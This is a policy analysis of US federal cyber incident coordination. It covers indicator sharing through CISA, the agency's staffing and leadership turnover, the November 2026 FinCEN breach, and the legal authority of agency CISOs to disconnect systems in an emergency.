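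If the agencies rely on email, Agency A's managers and lawyers first decide what to send to CISA. CISA's analysts check the details, remove anything that identifies Agency A and write a four-page PDF. Someone at each of the other agencies then has to open the email and copy the address into the firewall and search tools, along with the file's fingerprint, a code calculated from its contents.

With machine-readable sharing, agency A sends CISA a short record with labeled fields for the address, the fingerprint, the time of the attack, the SOC's confidence and who may see the data. STIX is a common format for such records. An analyst at CISA checks the record and releases it, and the other agencies' tools download it and start searching.

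| Step | Email and PDF | Machine-readable record |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A decides what it can send | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| CISA checks the information and prepares the warning | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| The warning reaches the other SOCs | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| The details get into their tools | 2 hours | 4 minutes |
| Total | 8 hours | 2 hours 5 minutes |

If the other agencies learn of the address by email, they can block it at 6 p.m., which protects only D. If they receive the machine-readable record instead, they can block it at 12:05 p.m., in time to protect all three.

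The advantage is smaller if the attacker uses a new address each time. The agencies then have to suspend the contractor's account. If they take an hour to decide, the faster warning protects C and D, while the email still protects only D. An AI agent could help by searching for a described pattern, such as a help-desk login from an unfamiliar place followed by a new administrator account. B might then find the intruder soon after the break-in.

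Fast sharing also spreads mistakes. If the address in the record belongs to a cloud service with many legitimate customers, automatic blocking could cut off public websites at several agencies within minutes. A safer rule would let tools automatically search for every address but block one only if its record has a high confidence rating and the address is not on a list of essential services.

None of this requires new technology. The Department of Homeland Security launched a machine-readable service, Automated Indicator Sharing, in 2016, ten years before Duffy complained about PDFs, and CISA later took it over. The delay must therefore have causes besides the lack of a format. Participants in the 2024 exercise suggested that the government release technical details as it gets them instead of waiting to finish a full report, which would not require AI.

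### Delays that AI cannot remove

In the faster version of the example, people spend two hours of the total 2 hours and 5 minutes deciding and checking. An AI tool could prepare the record for them, but some of the delay comes from the law, a lack of trust or confusion about who should act.

Logs from a tax or health agency may contain legally protected personal data, so lawyers may want to read the logs before the agency shares them. If an intelligence agency supplied some of the evidence, someone has to remove classified details before most SOC staff can see it. In the 2024 exercise, CISA found that consulting lawyers and senior leaders could slow reporting, though many of the participants were companies, which worry more about liability than federal agencies do. Agencies could avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance that addresses and file fingerprints can go to CISA without a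 legal review of each case.

Trust affects both how much agencies report and how readily they act on warnings. Participants in the exercise who reported an incident received no follow-up, which gave them less reason to report the next one. Civilian agencies have to report anyway, but an agency that expects no help may send only the minimum. Agencies that receive warnings will hesitate to let their tools act on CISA's records if they don't know how often the records are wrong, so CISA could publish the error rate. Some agencies are already reluctant to give CISA direct access to their monitoring tools.

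Unclear responsibility may be the hardest problem. In the example, the contractor could stop the attack at all four agencies by disabling one account, but each agency has its own contract and may assume that another has already called the contractor. CISA may not have a contract with the contractor. The agencies could agree in advance which of them will call, but that would not settle who may disconnect a system inside an agency.

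### CISA's staff losses and hiring plans

The plan depends heavily on CISA, which must check the first warning and send it to everyone else. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, says the administration also forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

Michael Daniel, the White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, told Axios that CISA would normally keep policymakers informed about how threats are changing but now lacks "the bench strength". He was talking about policy discussions, but that shortage could matter even more during an attack on several agencies, when CISA would have to check reports and help more than one victim at once.

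CISA is trying to rebuild its workforce, and in June 2026 it was preparing to hire hundreds of people, according to *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By late November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and CISA planned to hire at least 600 more people, according to *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026).

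CISA had a little over 3,000 employees in early 2025, and 1,000 new ones would roughly replace those who have left since. Replacing their experience, including their knowledge of whom to call at each agency, would take longer. The 2024 exercise found that such relationships are key to coordination, even in a highly automated field. The hiring plan is also hard to reconcile with the proposed budget cut.

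### New cyber leaders and the October task force

Since Sean Cairncross left in November 2026, Jay Clayton has run the national cyber director's office while Kirsten Davies awaits Senate confirmation. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, faces opposition from both parties.

A former senior cyber official told Sabin that constant turnover has left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". The national cyber director's office has also shrunk during President Trump's second term.

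The administration disagrees. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the president has made cybersecurity a top national security priority and is taking a "whole-of-government approach". A senior official said Clayton's intelligence and AI work overlaps with cybersecurity, and CISA praised LoSapio's technical expertise. The change could also bring in a more experienced director, since Davies is a former chief information security officer of the consumer goods company Unilever, while Cairncross had no formal cybersecurity experience before his nomination.

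New leaders probably make little difference to whether a SOC can warn CISA on a given night, since career staff handle those reports. Leaders matter more for setting rules, because a senior official would have to persuade many agencies to accept a deadline for CISA to pass on warnings or an agreement to share addresses without legal review.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI's security risks. It would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA did not appear in the plans and was still missing from public discussions of the task force a month later. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA the task force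 could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

CISA could be helping behind the scenes, and CDO Magazine reports that it is a partner in the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The task force's announced job is to deal with outside organizations, so CISA's absence from it does not directly affect how agencies warn each other. But if an AI company tells the task force about a new kind of attack, someone still has to pass the details to CISA and the agencies' security operations centers.

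Clayton leads both the task force and the national cyber director's office, so he is well placed to close that gap. A former CISA official told Sabin that the arrangement could also concentrate more authority in the White House.

The arrangements may change again. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House was reorganizing how it handles cyber policy and operations. On 26 November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems. Modern systems would help agencies share data, but each agency would still need to know whom to warn.

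### The Treasury breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) disclosed that an intruder had entered "a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial companies. It took some systems offline but kept its filing website running, extended deadlines for affected companies, and kept a hotline open for urgent reports. These steps match the playbook's containment stage.

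The FBI and CISA joined the investigation, which had found no evidence of a breach of FinCEN's main databases on suspicious transactions and company ownership (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). FinCEN had not said how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted or whether anyone took data (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). There is no known evidence that the attacker used AI.

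The same day, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of a system for analyzing publicly available information. Otto reported that it was unclear whether the two incidents were related. To find out, investigators would have to compare addresses, files and methods from a civilian agency with those from intelligence agencies outside CISA's authority. A shared format and prior legal agreement would save time in cases like this.

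A House committee discussed the Treasury breach with four financial regulators at a hearing on 1 December. Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the agency responsible for catching financial criminals "became the victim of one". According to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026), she blamed a rollback of safeguards, among other things. She may be right, but nobody can check until FinCEN explains how the intruder got in.

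The regulators defended their own security. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said the Fed works with partners across the government to keep up with new threats. Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said his agency uses the Treasury's cybersecurity resources because it is a Treasury bureau. FinCEN is also a Treasury bureau. Shared resources should make it easier for the two to warn each other, but a weakness in those resources could expose both.

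None of the four regulators runs FinCEN's systems, so the hearing was a poor test of how agencies had coordinated. It would be more useful to have a timeline of when FinCEN first detected the intruder, when it told CISA, and when other agencies received details that their tools could search for. No such timeline is public as of early December 2026.

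## The authority of agency security chiefs

Michael Duffy promised in February to let agency CISOs decide "in a moment's notice" how to respond to warnings of an attack, according to FedScoop. The promise also covered decisions about budgets, resources and plans.

In that account, Duffy did not say whether CISOs would get new powers or more help using the ones they have. His earlier remarks fit the second possibility better, since they described work that doesn't require a change in the law. In September 2025, he said his office was working with CISOs to cut redundant tools and with agencies to improve their response to AI incidents, CyberScoop reported.

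OMB was promising CIOs more authority at about the same time. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026) describes a memo in which Greg Barbaccia, then the federal CIO, told agency CIOs they would have "ultimate decision-making authority" over all IT purchases. An agency's CISO usually works for its CIO, so the two promises are compatible only if the CISO decides on the CIO's behalf.

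### What the law says

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) never uses the title CISO. It calls the position "senior agency information security officer". The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* divides the work as follows:

| Official | Legal role in security |
|---|---|
| Agency head | Is responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, and delegates to the CIO the authority to ensure compliance |
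| CIO | Maintains the agency-wide security program and designates the CISO |
| CISO | Carries out the CIO's security responsibilities, has security as the primary duty, and heads an office with the resources to help |
| Other senior officials | Provide security for the systems that support their own operations |

A separate section of the U.S. Code requires the CIO to report directly to the agency head. FISMA gives the CISO no such reporting line, no budget, and no explicit power to shut down a system.

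However, FISMA also strengthens the CISO's position by requiring the agency head to ensure that senior officials, including bureau CIOs, carry out their security duties as the agency CIO directs. Since the CISO carries out the agency CIO's responsibilities, the CISO has a good legal basis for instructing a bureau with the CIO's backing, but very little if the two disagree.

The law requires each agency to have procedures for limiting the risk from an incident "before substantial damage is done" and plans to keep its systems operating. These requirements conflict when the only quick way to stop an attacker is to turn off a public service. The law does not specify who decides in an emergency.

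### Who controls the money

The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA) requires a large agency's CIO to approve its IT contracts. A CISO can recommend a security product but cannot approve the purchase unless the CIO has delegated that approval.

OMB reinforced this arrangement on 31 March 2026 with Memorandum M-26-10. Starting in May, CIOs had to send OMB a monthly list of the IT contracts they personally approved. The last of six reports was due on 10 October unless OMB extended the requirement, and no extension is known. The memorandum does not mention CISOs. In *Cutting the waste*, an announcement of the policy, Barbaccia said that CIOs are responsible for "interrogating every IT purchase".

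M-26-10 could still help CISOs by requiring agencies to ask their vendors how much of each product the agency uses and what it pays. A CISO who wants to replace a redundant tool could use those figures to show, for example, that the agency pays for 10,000 licenses and uses 3,000.

Even a CISO with full spending power could not buy much on short notice, because agencies plan their budgets long in advance and new contracts take time. But an agency can do some of the budgeting and contracting before an attack. If the CIO approves a contract for outside investigators in January, the CISO could call them in on a Saturday night in June without starting a new purchase.

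### Disconnecting a benefits system

In this hypothetical case, an agency's benefits system takes 300 claims an hour and sends payments to 30,000 people at 6 p.m. each day. At 1 p.m. on a Tuesday, the security operations center (SOC) sees an administrator's account copying the records of 60,000 different claimants an hour. The copying could be theft or a backup that nobody told the SOC about, and investigators need two hours to find out which.

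The CISO wants to disconnect the system immediately. Under this agency's procedures, two people have to agree:

- The CIO is responsible for the security program and for the network the system runs on. The CIO agrees within ten minutes.
- The head of the benefits program is responsible for paying claimants and, under FISMA, for the security of the systems that support that work. The program head wants proof first.

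If they cannot agree, the decision goes to the agency head, who is in a meeting. So staff leave the system running until the investigators finish at 3 p.m.

If the agency head had signed an order months earlier letting the CISO disconnect the system first and explain afterward, staff could have disconnected it by 1:10 p.m. Restarting the system after a false alarm takes an hour.

| Result | CIO and program head must agree | CISO acts under an advance order |
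|---|---|---|
| Records stolen, if the theft is real | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Payments delayed, if the theft is real | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| People unable to file a claim that afternoon, if the alarm is false | None | 850 |
| Payments delayed, if the alarm is false | None | None |

Acting first looks much better here. If nine out of ten such alarms are false, the order would protect 110,000 people's records over ten alarms, and about 7,650 people would have to file their claims later in the day. It would also keep the number of people whose records are stolen well below 100,000, the level that automatically makes a theft a major incident.

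The result is different if the alarm comes at 4:30 p.m. The investigators would finish at 6:30, so disconnecting the system first would stop that evening's payments whether or not the theft was real. Over ten alarms, the order would still protect 110,000 records, but it would delay 300,000 payments that would otherwise have gone out on time. Some claimants need the money that day for food or rent. A stolen record may lead to fraud months later or to nothing, so the two harms are hard to compare.

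A good advance order would therefore be specific. It should cover:

- which systems the CISO may disconnect, and the hours when the program head must still agree;
- how much evidence is enough;
- which milder steps to try first, such as suspending the account or blocking outgoing connections;
- how long the system can stay offline before the CIO and the program head have to approve an extension;
- who decides if nobody can reach the CISO; and
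- how people can file urgent claims in the meantime, for example by telephone.

In the 4:30 case, suspending the administrator's account might stop the copying without affecting the payments. If an AI tool detects the copying, the order should also specify whether the tool may suspend the account without human approval.

An order like this moves a difficult discussion from the middle of an attack to a calm period before one. The program head may still object, but can do so with payment schedules and outage figures at hand. There is no known public count of agencies with such orders.

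### What auditors have found

The most detailed audit of agency chief information security officers (CISOs) is ten years old. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Security Officers* (2016) reviewed the security policies of 24 large agencies and surveyed their CISOs. It examined whether each agency had defined the CISO's role in 11 activities, such as testing security controls and responding to incidents. Thirteen agencies had not defined the role for at least one of these activities.

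The most common gap was in planning how to recover systems after a disruption. Seven agencies had not defined the CISO's role in that planning, which includes deciding what happens to a benefits system that has to go offline. At the State Department, a separate security bureau handled incident response, and officials said the arrangement was deliberate.

GAO also asked the CISOs what limited their authority.

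| Challenge | CISOs who called it large or moderate, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Competing priorities between operations and security | 18 |
| Coordinating with bureaus | 13 |
| Overseeing people outside the CISO's own chain of command | 12 |
| Overseeing IT contractors | 12 |
| The CISO's place in the hierarchy | 10 |

One CISO said they had no power to make bureaus carry out department-wide decisions, but found that cooperation won considerable support. Another reported that coordinating with bureaus could slow incident response. A third said they had no dedicated budget and relied on the CIO's. At another agency, the bureaus paid for the security office, which created tension between the department's security needs and the bureaus' priorities.

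These are the opinions of officials who might want more authority, and GAO did not measure whether stronger CISOs had fewer or shorter incidents. Nine of the 24 said their place in the hierarchy was not a problem, which is a reason to doubt that moving every CISO up the organization chart would help much. Conflict between security and daily operations was a far more common complaint, and a CISO at any level would face it.

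Agencies have since filled many of the gaps in their written policies. GAO has closed its recommendations to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, the Interior, Justice, State and Transportation as implemented. State defined its CISO's role in incident response by April 2023, and Transportation filled its last gap by February 2025, more than eight years after the audit. A closed recommendation shows that an agency has put the CISO's role in writing, but not that its bureaus will obey the CISO in practice.

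In 2014, Congress amended FISMA to require agency heads to ensure that senior officials carry out their security responsibilities and that all staff are held accountable for following the security program. GAO recommended that OMB explain how agencies should do this and what part the CISO should play. OMB partially agreed but does not intend to issue the guidance, and the recommendation was still open in March 2025, the date of the latest known update. OMB told GAO in 2016 that detailed instructions might hamper agencies' missions, and that it preferred to use regular performance reviews and meetings with agency officials.

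OMB has a point, because a weather service and a benefits agency need different rules on when to turn off a system. But OMB could require each agency to name the person who makes that decision and let the agency choose who it is.

The CIO's authority has been unclear too. In 2018 GAO asked OMB to define the authority CIOs are supposed to have over IT spending. Federal News Network describes efforts to strengthen CIOs that began with a 1996 law and continued with two more laws, a 2011 OMB memo and a 2018 executive order. Thirty years of similar promises to CIOs are a reason to be cautious about a promise to CISOs that comes with no details.

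### Circular A-130 and its revision

Circular A-130, OMB's main policy on managing federal information, is the obvious place to settle a CISO's authority. A circular contains instructions that OMB expects to remain in effect for two years or more, according to the CIO Council's *OMB Circulars*. OMB's July 2016 revision of A-130 was the first since 2000, according to the White House (2016).

The 2016 version replaced periodic compliance checks with continuous monitoring and made managers and employees share responsibility for security, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB updates federal information management policies*. It also requires each agency to have its CIO designate a security officer, as FISMA does, and to hold all staff accountable for following security rules. GAO criticized it for not explaining how agencies should do this.

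"Shared responsibility" is a sensible rule for everyday security because a CISO cannot personally protect every password. It is less useful in an emergency, when one official has to decide whether to disconnect a system that several may be responsible for.

President Biden's January 2025 order gave OMB three years to update the circular, so the deadline is January 2028. No draft or revised version is known as of December 2026. OMB still has time, but if it uses all of it, agencies will spend about another year piloting AI tools under a policy from 2016.

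### What has changed since February 2026

No known OMB memorandum, bill or statute since Duffy's speech has expanded CISOs' powers. As of March 2026, the official text of FISMA's section on agency responsibilities listed no amendment after 2018. In early July, the White House list of OMB memorandums had no title about CISOs' authority. A short provision in a large spending or defense bill would be easier to miss.

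The changes that did come gave CISOs more work. OMB's May 2026 logging memorandum requires each agency's CISO to submit a logging plan to OMB and CISA, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). CISA's June directive requires agencies to fix some software flaws within three days. A CISO may now have to get a public website taken offline over a weekend to install a patch, but has no more authority to order this than before.

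### The case for stronger CISOs and the case against

The best argument for giving CISOs more authority is speed, because every extra approval takes time. A single decision-maker also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. If the CISO alone could disconnect the benefits system and waited three hours, the agency head knows whom to ask about the delay, whereas three officials who all had to agree can blame one another.

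CIOs also face a conflict of interest because they are responsible for keeping systems both running and secure. A CIO under pressure has a reason to keep a system on, because an outage is visible within minutes while a theft may stay hidden for months. One CISO told GAO that agencies tend to favor keeping existing operations running over fixing weaknesses promptly.

The same conflict is an argument for leaving the decision with the CIO, who has to consider both kinds of harm. A CISO judged only on security has a reason to disconnect systems too often. The agency could reduce this problem by also basing the CISO's performance review on the hours of service lost to false alarms.

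A CISO with separate spending power could buy a monitoring tool that does not work with the network the CIO is building, and the agency would then pay to connect the two. OMB would also find it harder to hold CIOs responsible for all IT spending, which is the purpose of M-26-10.

Large departments have a further problem because their bureaus may have their own CISOs. If two bureaus share a login service, one bureau's CISO might suspect a break-in and turn the service off, which would also stop the other bureau from paying claims. The second bureau's CISO, having seen no sign of an attack, might then turn it back on and let the intruder return. Giving both CISOs more power would make this worse. The department should give its own CISO the final decision on shared systems and leave each bureau's CISO in charge of systems only that bureau uses.

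A narrow emergency power is therefore easier to justify than a general one. Speed matters most in the first hour of an attack, and a temporary disconnection is usually easy to reverse. A contract or a three-year plan is harder to undo, and waiting a day for the CIO's opinion on one rarely does much damage.

### What OMB can change without Congress

FISMA gives OMB the power to set security policy and oversee how agencies carry it out, in the U.S. Code section *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. The same section lets Homeland Security include requirements for dealing with urgent risks in its binding directives. In a crisis that affects many agencies, CISA can therefore order them to act, even if an individual CIO would prefer otherwise.

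| Change | Who can probably make it |
|---|---|
| Let one agency's CISO disconnect certain systems in an emergency | The agency head and CIO |
| Require every agency to have a written emergency order and test it | OMB, by memorandum or in Circular A-130 |
| Give the CISO a formal part in budget and contract reviews | OMB or the agency head, if the CIO keeps the final approval |
| Have agencies order certain protective steps during a widespread attack | Homeland Security, through CISA |
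| Make the CISO independent of the CIO | Congress |
| Move the final approval of security contracts from the CIO to the CISO | Congress |
| Give CISOs their own appropriation, which the agency cannot spend on other IT | Congress |

The first two changes would cover most of what Duffy described for emergencies. OMB could make the second without waiting for the new circular by issuing a memorandum, as it did to replace the government's logging rules. The memorandum could give agencies 90 days to name the person who can disconnect each important public system at any hour, and to run a drill that records how long the decision takes.
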